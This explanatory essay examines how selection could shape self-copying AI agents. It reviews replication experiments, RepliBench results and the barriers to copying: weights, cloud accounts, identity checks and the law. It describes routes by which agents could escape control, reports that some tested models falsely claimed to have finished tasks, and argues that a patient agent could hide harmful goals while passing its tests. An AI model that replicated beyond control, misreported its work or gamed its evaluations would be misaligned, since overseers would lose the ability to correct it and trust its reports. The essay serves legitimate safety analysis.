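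Selection depends most on whether people's ability to detect bad behaviour keeps up as models improve. In the earlier example, operators had to catch just over 8% of the corner-cutters each month to stop them gaining on the honest agents. Suppose operators catch 20% at first, but each new generation of models is better at the work and harder to check, so the share caught drops by a quarter each time. Over the next four generations it falls to 15%, 11%, 8.4% and 6.3%. At 6.3%, the corner-cutters begin to gain, even though their motives haven't changed.

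Better checking could prevent this. Boudry cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests, and that competition itself has encouraged companies to develop better alignment methods. Müller and colleagues worry that such tests examine only behaviour. Boudry replies that dog breeders judged by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing genetics. But unlike dogs, capable models might get better at passing their tests as they become more useful.

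Müller and colleagues don't think an agent needs greater intelligence to cause harm. Their example, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the behaviour of much more intelligent hosts. An agent that copied itself efficiently could become a problem just by using up computing power and electricity that people need. This danger arises only if agents can keep reproducing without human control.

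### How near self-directed reproduction is

Müller and colleagues think the change could come soon. In their reply, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other machines to do so. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities but argue that the abilities would allow it to begin. Because the possible harm includes societal collapse, they want governments to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

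Boudry doesn't think current techniques are bringing AI close to that point. *Evolvable AI* gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and keeps promising versions. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions reproduce. He also objects to a comparison with the origin of COVID-19, because the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say their point was that people knew the routes by which new diseases emerge and could have regulated them better.

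Boudry also criticises Müller and colleagues' appeal to precaution. He argues that people opposed nuclear energy and genetically modified crops on the same grounds. In his account, opposition to nuclear energy led to tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, and a ban on one modified rice led to stunted growth and blindness. He does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so his disagreement with them over policy is narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests.

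A population of self-copying agents would persist outside the laboratory only if each agent left an average of more than one working successor before somebody shut it down or its money ran out. If every 100 agents made 20 new copies a week and defenders removed 30% of the total, a population of 100 would fall to 84 after a week and about 50 after a month. Successful copying in a laboratory provides evidence about the copying rate but very little about the removal rate. To evolve, the population would also need inherited variation.

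Boudry expects agents to reproduce in the wild at some point, through an accident or a deliberate release. He doesn't think this would be the end of the world, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and computer viruses haven't destroyed the internet. He expects defenders to adapt, probably with the help of domesticated AI, as the agents evolve ways around existing controls.

A reader of Boudry's essay on the magic brooms points out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors. The first escaped agents would likewise start with whatever docility their developers had given them. How long they kept it would depend on the variation among them, because a variant that already exists can take over quickly. Boudry often writes as though dangerous drives would take thousands or even millions of generations to evolve, which may be true of complex drives that start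 from nothing. But if one agent in a million already lacked the usual docility, and this let it multiply by 1.2 each generation while the rest multiplied by 1.1, its descendants would make up half the population after about 159 generations.

In what appears to be his article in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks is also cautious about the claim in *Evolvable AI* that AI may be a major evolutionary transition, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. AI systems are becoming more complex and combining into teams, but he points out that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. Whether AI counts as a major transition makes little difference to how soon agents could reproduce by themselves.

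### Whether competition eliminates costly values

Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent AI would let blind evolution shape it, since it could design its own successors. A single AI in control of everything could probably avoid such evolution. If many AIs were competing, each could design its successors, but none could decide which lineages would grow fastest. An AI that cared about something other than growth might then have to give up that goal or be displaced by faster-growing competitors.

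Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how evolution could favour agents that put everything into reproduction over agents that, like people, also spend time and resources on play, art, friendship and other things that do little to help them reproduce. In one of his scenarios, the successful uploaded human minds do nothing but work. In another, they hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised programs, until the economy is highly productive but nobody in it is conscious. He concludes that avoiding such outcomes may require a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that can control evolution or change which behaviour succeeds.

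Suppose one lineage reinvests everything it earns and grows 10% a year, while another spends a tenth of its earnings on music and grows 9%. If they start out equal, the musical lineage's share falls to 1% after about 500 years, though it still grows in absolute terms while there are more chips to buy. Once there are none, competition can raise the rent on chips until an agent that spends nothing on itself only just breaks even. An agent that spends a tenth of its income on music can't pay that rent, and its lineage shrinks.

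Shulman is more optimistic. His 2012 blog post *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* argues that agents who care about the long run can expand as efficiently as any others and pursue their values later. A sufficiently patient agent that loves music for its own sake has the same reason to acquire resources as one that wants only to reproduce, because more resources now mean more music in the end. Competition would then eliminate impatient agents, but not necessarily those that value things other than reproduction.

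After a century, the lineage that reinvests everything has grown about 13,800-fold, and the one that buys music along the way has grown about 5,500-fold. If competition then ends and the first lineage also loves music, it can afford two and a half times as much as the second. So a large part of the disagreement with Bostrom is about when agents spend on what they value.

Putting off a goal such as music until the competition is over works only if the competition eventually ends, perhaps because everyone has secure property or because one coalition has won. If rivals can always take whatever an agent doesn't spend on growth or defence, the agent never gets to pursue that goal. The agent's values also have to survive the wait. If each generation had a 1% chance of losing them, only about 37% of lineages would still have them after a hundred generations. Exact copying would help preserve them,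 and so would the practice Shulman describes of returning to a tested saved state and deleting copies before they change.

An agent can't put off acting on some values until the competition ends. One that objects to creating miserable workers, for example, can't create billions of them now and make up for it later, because the misery would already have happened. Bostrom's worry therefore applies more strongly to values about how agents live during the competition than to values about what they do afterward with the resources they gain.

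The argument for patience also applies to goals people wouldn't want an agent to have. A patient agent with a harmful goal could do excellent work, pass its tests and earn more copies for as long as people controlled its reproduction. Its breeders would see the same behaviour from a docile agent, so they would have no basis for choosing between the two.

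## Experiments with populations that reproduce

Researchers have built populations of programs and observed them reproducing, though these are smaller than the populations of future agents that much of the debate about selection concerns. In some experiments each program copies itself, while in others the experimenters act as breeders, using software that removes the programs that fail and copies the ones that succeed.

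### Parasites in computer memory

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a block of computer memory that he seeded with a single hand-written program. The program only copied its own instructions into free memory. Copying sometimes went wrong, so some descendants differed from their parents. As *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (2023) explains, Tierra stopped programs from overwriting one another, and once they had filled the memory, it deleted the oldest to make room for new ones. A program therefore left descendants only if it finished a copy before it was deleted.

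Shorter programs took fewer steps to copy. Ray's original had 80 instructions, and programs with only 45 soon appeared. They had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead, which was possible because Tierra let programs use their neighbours' code but not change it. These parasites, which nobody had written, could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts, but only while there were hosts nearby. If a parasite spread too far, it had too few hosts left to copy itself.

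Tierra inspired Avida, which researchers at Caltech created in 1993, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. Avida's programs occupy a grid. In the version that *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes, each program is a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26. To reproduce, a program sets aside memory for a daughter, copies itself there instruction by instruction, and splits the daughter off. The programs compete for space and processor time, and Avida gives extra time to those that evolve to perform certain logical operations on numbers.

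Suppose a program needs 200 steps to copy itself and gets 20 steps a turn, so it reproduces every ten turns. A mutant that also performs a rewarded operation needs 220 steps but gets 40 a turn, so it reproduces every five and a half turns. Its descendants will soon fill the grid, even though the operation doesn't help with copying. Adami and Brown (1994), in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, describe this effect and report that once the ability has spread, a newborn program without it gets much less time than average and can't compete. They also report that parasites arise much as they do in Tierra.

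*Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* treats Avida as real evolution instead of a simulation of it, since its programs meet Lewontin's conditions. That seems right, but the programs evolve in a very small environment, where researchers supply the computer and decide which operations earn extra processor time. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, point out that closed systems such as Tierra and Avida have typically produced a burst of novelty and then levelled off. Tierra and Avida are good evidence that parasites can evolve without anyone intending it, but they tell us little about how far evolution would go among agents with access to the outside world.

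### When computing uses up energy

Programs in Tierra and Avida compete for processor time but can't take it from each other directly. Jha and colleagues added that possibility. They filled a simulated world with 16,384 programs, each consisting of 32 random bytes of machine code. In every period, each program receives 24 units of energy and is paired with another. The two share 64 bytes of memory, and every instruction either program runs uses one unit of energy.

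A program reproduces only if its code writes itself over its partner's half of the memory, because there is no command for reproducing. Given enough random bytes and mutations, such code appears by chance and then spreads. Programs can also evolve an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it.

The shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand has 11 bytes. If running it uses 11 units, a program that copies itself without stealing gains 24 − 11 = 13 units from the meeting. Suppose stealing takes 10 units from the partner, of which the thief gets 8. One program's gain is then as follows.

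| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | 13 | 3 |
| Program steals | 21 | 11 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two firms that choose whether to expand. Stealing stayed rare in the experiment, although standard models predict that thieves will take over when programs meet at random and can't remember past partners.

Jha and colleagues attribute this to the link between energy and copying. A program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 100 units runs, on average, four instructions for every one run by a partner with 25. Two programs that steal drain each other's energy and may not have enough left to finish a copy. Programs that don't steal build up energy, and can later overwrite a stealing program that has less energy before it finishes its own work.

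The energy wasted in stealing doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers varied the share of stolen energy that reached the thief from 25% to 95%, thieves made up between 17% and 21% of the population on average, with no clear trend. The amount stolen at a time had a larger but irregular effect. Thieves averaged 31% of the population when they took 16 units, 8% when they took 24 and 30% when they took 64. Starvation can't fully explain this pattern, because it should have made the largest thefts among the least successful.

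A simpler model suggests that the outcome may depend on when stolen energy starts to count toward reproduction. Thieves take over if the energy from a theft immediately helps them win the right to reproduce, while honest programs take over if that right depends on the energy each program had before the meeting. When programs could inherit different rules about this timing, honest programs won in two of the three environments tested and survived in large numbers in the third, where even two thieves gained energy from meeting.

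The researchers also rewarded programs with energy for adding their own number to either a fixed number or their partner's number, which took more steps. If both partners did the harder sum, each received six times the usual energy ration, compared with five times if both did the easy one. But if one did the harder sum first and the other then did the easy one, the first received twice the ration and the second seven times. The programs mostly evolved to do the harder sum. They solved fewer problems of either kind when the environment gave them more energy without requiring work, as expected if selection was maintaining the ability to solve them.

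"Cooperation" here means only avoiding waste, since even a program that never steals reproduces by erasing its partner's code. Cooperation depended on the environment. When some places on the grid supplied much more energy than others, populations whose programs met at random remained simple and kept little energy, while those whose programs met only their neighbours became complex and kept more. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that competition always favours theft, but it doesn't show that people would be safe from agents that had learned to cooperate with one another.

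### Fining errors or charging for words

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, published in October 2026, Charlie Pilgrim and three colleagues tested selection on language-model agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in each round they all received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They had no calculator. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each problem.

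Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined an agent 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they ignored errors but charged one unit for every token the agent wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it was bankrupt and the software replaced it. The software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent started with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

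The agents had no information about the payments or the bankruptcies, no memory of earlier rounds and no feedback. They couldn't plan to exploit the market, so any adaptation had to come from selection among prompts.

Both markets were harsh. Where errors cost money, an agent that is right with probability *p* earns an average of

100 − 500 × (1 − *p*)

a round, so it has to be right 80% of the time to break even. Where tokens cost money, it breaks even at 100 tokens a problem. The first agents were right 37% of the time and wrote a little over 300 tokens, so in either market a typical one lost more than 200 units a round and went bankrupt after about five rounds.

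A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. This condition showed how prompts changed when nothing favoured one over another. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Largest lineage's share of the final population |
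|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote out less of their working cost less to run but made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. One surviving prompt from the token market included the line "Silence is mandatory", while one from the other market included an instruction to double-check calculations.

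Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance (*p* = 0.12 after correction for the number of tests), but Claude may also have tended to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrote them, which would raise accuracy without any selection. Comparing each market with the neutral condition in the last round is therefore a fairer measure of selection. By that measure, fining errors raised accuracy by 27 points and charging for tokens lowered it by 57, both statistically significant differences. Agents in the market with fines also wrote more tokens than those in the neutral condition, but that difference was not significant.

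Selection also narrowed the population's ancestry. The token market replaced an average of 1.99 agents a round, almost the same as the neutral condition, but in eight of its ten runs every agent at the end descended from a single one of the 20 founders. This never happened in the neutral runs. Ancestry narrowed partly because only the five most profitable agents could become parents.

Selection in the token market was still under way in the last round. The average agent there used 160 tokens a problem and was still losing 60 units a round, while the average agent in the market with fines was earning 70. More rounds might have led to even shorter answers in the token market.

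An operator who pays by the token and never checks the results could produce agents like these unintentionally. The bug-fixing firm's customers would complain long before accuracy fell to 10%, but they might not notice a slower decline in a quality that is harder to check. The researchers didn't test a market that both fined errors and charged for tokens, which would be closer to the firm's situation.

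The experimenters' procedure chose the parents, rewrote their prompts and gave each new agent its starting money. No agent could copy itself, so the experiment is an example of the breeder scenario. It supports the worry that breeders may get traits they never asked for, but it involved only one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers had adjusted some of the settings in a pilot.

In their review of earlier work, Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) in which agents decided how much to give one another. The top half survived each generation, and new agents devised strategies after hearing advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, giving increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those that used GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, so some of the change may have come from how each model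 rewrites strategies.

### Agents that pay each other

The agents in *Economy of Minds* earn money from one another as well as from the experimenters. Each agent has a fixed bid, a balance and two prompts, one for when to act and one for what to do. At each step of a task, the highest bidder among the agents that offer to act does so and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a checker bids 5, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the executor. The executor receives 5 from the checker, and the checker receives the reward. Their profits are 1, 2 and 5. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 5 while the other two still make a profit. A checker that often takes over bad work will go bankrupt, and then nobody pays the executor, so over many tasks the losses pass back to earlier agents in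 the chain.

Every agent pays rent between tasks. The system deletes agents with negative balances and adds altered copies of wealthy agents and revised versions of the bankrupt ones. The first time a new agent bids to act, its bid is slightly higher than any competing bid, so the system tries every new agent at least once.

The agents started with deliberately limited abilities. In the best run, a population that used the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.9% to 57.0% on a set of mathematics problems. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent without those limits.

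The average beat the single agent on questions about company finances. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copies of wealthy agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No amended versions of bankrupt agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |

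Reproduction mattered more than the auctions, and learning from failures mattered even more than reproduction. Without copies of wealthy agents, the population could still do well in a lucky run, but its results were much less reliable.

In another test, the researchers added an agent with every tool to a population of specialists that had one tool each. On these tasks, the added agent multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single instance, while two of the specialist groups grew to between five and eight members.

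The researchers set the rent, the rewards and the maximum population. Raising the rent tenfold lowered the average mathematics score only slightly, to 41.8%. The agents' money existed only inside the program, and a wealthy agent could not choose to save it, spend it on a better computer or have no offspring.

### A menu that includes reproduction

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let language-model agents decide when to reproduce. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Moving one square uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and a piece of food provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Having a child uses 150 units, so an agent that found food on every third move could gain enough energy to reproduce about every ten steps.

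For their main test of reproduction, Masumori and Ikegami made food plentiful and removed the options to share or attack. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few agents died. Most had a child soon after gathering enough food to do so, though a substantial minority gathered considerably more first. The researchers ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini, because a growing population required too many paid requests to the model. To limit this expense, they capped the population at 60 in later runs.

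The researchers interpret the growth as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce, since nobody had told the agents to do so. But the instructions explained that agents could reproduce and how many units this required, and "reproduce" was one of six actions an agent could choose at each step. An agent choosing at random would also have reproduced when it had enough units. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but did not compare their reproduction with random choice. In one example they print, an agent with 343 units, more than twice the number needed for a child, chooses to stay where it is rather than reproduce.

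In another test, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood next to each other on a grid with no food, and each could kill the other for energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the instructions also said that it was a player in a simulation game. These percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean five attacks and one attack. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy.

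In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal patch of poison. GPT-4o entered the poison only a third of the time, although it always fetched the treasure when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro entered it every time. If training gives models a survival instinct, as Masumori and Ikegami suggest, it didn't stop some of the most capable ones from following a fatal instruction.

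The study covers population growth but very little evolution, because all the agents in the growth test used the same model and basic instructions.

### Servers that rent more servers

An agent outside a simulation would have to pay for its computers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a program designed to do this. Each copy, or node, runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds its own Bitcoin. A person sets up the first node, and nodes then rent servers for their offspring through SporeStack, a marketplace that accepts Bitcoin. The nodes follow fixed rules and use no language model.

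A server costs €98 for 30 days, or €3.27 a day. Every 12 hours, a node checks its finances. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest node it can find and waits for its lease to expire. If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more server time. It then decides whether to create a child node.

A node measures its wealth in days of rent, counting prepaid time, credit and Bitcoin together. It has a child only if, after paying for it, the node would still have at least

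60 × (1 + *c*)

days left, where *c* is a number called caution. The first node has a caution of 0.5, so it has to keep 90 days. The child gets a server with 30 days of rent, plus 40% of the Bitcoin that its parent has left.

The researchers approximate that a parent with *R* days before the birth has 0.6 × *R* − 6 days after it. With a caution of 0.5, it therefore needs 160 days to have a child. A node with 300 days would give its first child 126 and keep 174. It would then give a second child about 76, keep 98 and stop. Without income, neither child could ever have a child of its own.

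The researchers gave the first node €10,000 and no income. The population reached 33 nodes within 25 days. The first node died on day 49, and the last ran out of money on day 153. Nodes had a median life of 90 days, which matches the 90 days of rent that a parent had to keep for itself. Reproduction couldn't create money, so it only divided the same 3,061 days of rent among more servers. One node that never reproduced could have run for more than eight years.

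In the second run, a simulated income kept the population going for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Between 40 and 80 nodes were usually alive. The median lifespan was 60 days, but a small number of rich nodes had enough children to replace the many that failed. The income was far from realistic. The researchers set it at ten times the rent because their test network lost about half the payments. They also had to pause the income whenever the population reached 60 and restart it when the population fell to 40, because all the nodes ran on one workstation. The run ended when that workstation crashed.

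Caution was the only trait that changed between generations. A child's caution equalled its parent's plus a small random amount, with a pull back towards 0.5, and stayed between 0.35 and 0.9. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected less cautious nodes to multiply faster when there was income, and more cautious nodes to survive better when there wasn't. Less cautious nodes did have about 50% more children during periods of income after day 200. But the more cautious nodes died slightly faster during pauses in income, at 0.0088 deaths per node per day compared with 0.0066. The pauses may have been too short for savings to matter.

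Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, but the make-up of the population doesn't clearly support this. By day 450, the least cautious third of the range accounted for about 40% of living nodes and the most cautious third for about 43%. The middle third had shrunk from 43% to 16%. Some of that decline would happen without selection, because every lineage starts at 0.5 and random changes spread the values out. Those changes alone would reduce the middle group to roughly 30%. A single run with no neutral condition can't show how much of the remaining decline came from selection rather than luck.

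The nodes ran almost the same code they would use on the real market, but the payment network and the server market were replicas. The Bitcoin was worthless test money, and the servers were separate compartments on the researchers' workstation. A simulated day took about 22 seconds. The tests show that the program can pay for a server, install itself and pass on money, even after interruptions, but not that anyone would pay for its services. Its storage would cost €241 per terabyte a month, about ten times the commercial rate, so it would need customers who wanted material that ordinary companies refuse to host.

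Dogariu and Pouwelse call EternalSeedBox the first self-replicating economic agent to acquire physical infrastructure through a commercial market. So far, this describes the program's design better than anything it has done. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) reports a 2022 trial in which an earlier, evolving program also reproduced on a test network. That program ran on a copy of the Ethereum blockchain, so it didn't have to rent a server.

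Every EternalSeedBox node checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs any changes it finds, so anyone who controls the repository can change the whole population.

### Breeding by token price

Spore.fun has put reproducing agents into a real market. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a blockchain company, developed it as a contest in which AI agents post on social media and have their own tradable cryptocurrency tokens. According to *Conversable Complexity* (2026), the agents run on protected hardware that limits direct human intervention, and selection comes from markets, online attention and contact with people and other agents.

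*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes the rules as of January 2025. An agent could have two children once its "fully diluted valuation" (the price of one token multiplied by the total number that will ever exist) reached 500,000. Such valuations are normally quoted in dollars, so an agent with a billion tokens could breed when their price reached $0.0005. People who owned the parent's tokens voted on what the children would be like. An agent died if its valuation fell too low, and its remaining assets went to its parent.

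The valuation can be a poor guide to what an agent has earned. If somebody buys a few tokens at a high price, the formula values every token at that price, including those that nobody has sold. Buyers might pay more because an agent is useful, because it is funny, or because they expect the price to rise. A lineage could therefore spread by attracting speculators, without earning enough from work to cover its running costs.

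Chaffer and colleagues include a family tree with three generations of agents. Hu and Rong treat Spore.fun as a test of whether evolution continues for longer in a system open to the outside world than in closed ones like Tierra. Its openness makes the setting more realistic but any result harder to explain. Researchers can't rerun the market with random deaths to find out which changes came from selection, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their agents. The breeding rule was automatic, but people still acted as breeders by setting the threshold, buying the tokens and voting on the offspring.

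### The experiments compared

| Experiment | What a copy inherits | What triggers copying | Scarce resource | Main finding | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Program code, with occasional errors | The program itself | Memory and processor time | Parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying code | Whether evolution would continue in an open environment |
| Avida | Program code, with occasional errors | The program itself | Grid space and processor time | Abilities that earned extra processor time spread | What would evolve without rewards chosen by researchers |
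| Jha and colleagues | Machine code written over a partner's | The program itself, once copying code has evolved | Energy for computing | Stealing stayed fairly rare, even among programs that met at random | Whether agents that cooperate with one another would spare outsiders |
| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | A reworded prompt | The experimenters' software, after a bankruptcy | Money in a simulated account | Accuracy rose to 94% when errors cost money and fell to 10% when tokens did | Whether agents would copy themselves, or how they would evolve if both errors and tokens cost money |
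| *Economy of Minds* | An altered prompt | The experimenters' software, based on wealth | Money inside the program | Copying wealthy agents and amending failed ones improved teams | What agents would do with real money of their own |
| Masumori and Ikegami | The same model and basic instructions | The agent, by choosing from a list of actions | Food on a grid | The population grew exponentially when food was plentiful | Whether the agents wanted offspring, or how they would evolve |
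| Dogariu and Pouwelse | Program code, money and a slightly changed level of caution | The program, when it can keep enough prepaid time | Money for server rent | 33 nodes ran out of money by day 153 without income; with income, the population lasted 510 days | Whether customers would pay enough to support it |
| Spore.fun | Traits chosen by a vote of token holders | An automatic rule based on the token's price | Buyers' money and attention | Agents produced at least three generations in a real market | Whether success came from useful work, speculation or luck |

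## How people could limit copying

Every copy in these experiments depended on something someone else controlled. An EternalSeedBox node, for example, needed its program, a rented server and Bitcoin for the rent, and it shut down when the money ran out. A language-model agent would also need a model's weights. People can limit copying by controlling access to any of these and can pass laws about the copies that operators make openly.

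### Weights, machines, money and owners

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can stop any instance of the model. Customers send text to the model and receive text back, so if an operator's agents multiply out of control, the developer can refuse their requests. This works even if an agent has installed its own program on other servers, because every copy still needs the developer's model.

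The developer loses this control if somebody takes the weight file, but the file's size makes it easier to guard. A machine that runs 100 agents at 40 tokens a second each sends out about 16,000 bytes of text a second, or 0.13 megabits. If the developer caps the machine's outgoing traffic at 1 megabit a second, the agents can still send all their text, but sending out a one-terabyte file would take 93 days instead of 13 minutes. The cap doesn't stop somebody from physically removing a disk. The developer also needs a separate, closely watched route for sending weights to its own new machines.

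A stolen model can't run without chips, and many people would have to rent them from cloud companies, which provide computers over the internet. These companies can check who new customers are, limit how much a new account can rent, and close accounts that nobody takes responsibility for. This works best for large models, which need expensive servers that few people own. Small models can run on home computers, which cloud companies don't control.

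Payment companies can cut off an agent's money. Banks have to verify who their customers are, a requirement called "know your customer". An agent has no legal identity, so it can't open an account to receive its earnings or pay for the servers it rents. It might use cryptocurrency, as the EternalSeedBox nodes do, or find a person to open the account. If a person opens the account, the identity check doesn't stop the agent, but the police can question that person.

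An operator that owns its weights, rents servers in its own name and pays by bank transfer passes all these checks, so only the law can limit how many copies it runs. The registration and liability rules that Hadfield and Koh discuss would apply here, as would a tax on copies. The law can also bar agents from owning property, so that whatever an agent earns belongs to a person or a company. An agent would then have no legal way to pay for a copy of itself, though this wouldn't stop an agent that broke the law.

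### What the tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, tests whether models could get past such barriers. Its *RepliBench*, announced in April 2025, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a working copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running beyond human control. It has 20 evaluations, which contain 65 tasks according to the announcement's text and 86 according to its diagram. The models work in sealed test environments, with simulated cloud and payment companies where possible.

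AISI tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is a lenient standard. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts would score 52%, if the attempts are independent.

The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They had more trouble getting past realistic defences around the weights and setting up copies that would keep running, and every model failed the identity check. In spring 2025, identity checks were therefore a much better barrier than any difficulty in renting a server. AISI expected models to get better at passing these checks because image generators were improving, so a check that relies only on photographs probably won't remain a good barrier.

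The scores may understate what the models could do. Some models reported finishing tasks they hadn't started, some refused once they noticed that the environment was simulated, and some skipped steps that seemed unethical. A refusal is reassuring about that model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what the same model could do with different instructions.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives success rates for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models remained better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping access to them. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed, and it had no evidence of models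 trying to replicate spontaneously. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate or would try to. These results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

A single strong control is very useful because an agent must complete several steps in sequence to copy itself. If an agent had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. If one control cut the chance at its stage to 5%, the agent would succeed only about 1% of the time. But if nobody noticed the failures and the agent could try a hundred times, it would have about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once. Companies therefore need to detect attempts, including failed ones, as well as block them.

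### When anyone can download the weights

Publishing a model's weights removes the first barrier, because the developer can no longer refuse requests, count instances or recall the model. AISI points out that users can quickly and cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, while developers of closed models can monitor use and enforce their rules. Cloud companies and banks can still check their customers, but someone with suitable chips at home needs neither. Ownership law still applies, though it is harder for the authorities to find out who is running which models.

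Keeping the best models closed doesn't prevent free copying for long. Using outside data, AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, even perfect security for a closed model's weights would delay free copying of an equally capable model by less than a year. AISI says safeguards on leading models can similarly create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which others can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Software companies could fix many weaknesses in six months, but that is a short time to pass a law.

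Open models also have advantages. More people can study and improve them, and no single company decides who may use them. The main reason for caution is that a developer can't withdraw a published model if it later turns out to be dangerous.

### How many successors each copy leaves

Some unauthorised copies may get past all these controls. Whether they become numerous depends on *R*, the average number of successors each one leaves before somebody removes it. If *n* new copies also appear from outside in each period, through thefts or accidents, the population changes according to

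*N*(next period) = *R* × *N*(now) + *n*.

With *R* at 0.8 and 10 new copies each period, the population rises from 10 to 18 to about 24 and eventually settles at

*n* / (1 − *R*) = 10 / 0.2 = 50.

At that size, 40 successors and 10 newcomers replace the 50 copies that defenders remove.

| Successors per copy (*R*) | Population with 10 new copies each period |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Settles at 25 |
| 0.8 | Settles at 50 |
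| 0.95 | Settles at 200 |
| 1 | Grows by 10 each period |
| 1.2 | Reaches about 1,900 after 20 periods and keeps growing |

Preventing half the thefts and accidents would halve the population in the first three rows. In the last row, it would delay growth by only about four periods.

How quickly defenders remove copies can determine whether the number of copies grows. A copy that makes 0.4 successors a week and survives for two weeks leaves an average of 0.8, so the population shrinks. If defenders need three weeks to find it, it leaves 1.2 and the population grows.

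A growing population eventually runs short of hosts. If copies try suitable machines at random and can't use one that already has a copy, a population with an *R* of 1.2 levels off when it occupies a sixth of the machines, because only five attempts in six then succeed and the effective *R* falls to 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. With an *R* of 5, the population would level off at four-fifths. If defenders also fix the weakness that let each copy in, the supply of hosts shrinks and the population eventually declines.

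Luck matters most while there are few copies. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.2, a single copy's line still dies out about 69% of the time. Three separate escapes would all die out about a third of the time, so a few failed escapes would be weak evidence that defenders had pushed *R* below 1. If ten copies escaped, the chance that all their lines would die out is only about 2%.

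### The record against worms

Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, have had an *R* well above 1. The Slammer worm infected about 75,000 servers in January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. Network operators then blocked its traffic, and the servers' owners installed a fix that had been available for six months. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers. Defenders contained both worms without removing every copy, and Conficker survived for years on machines that nobody updated.

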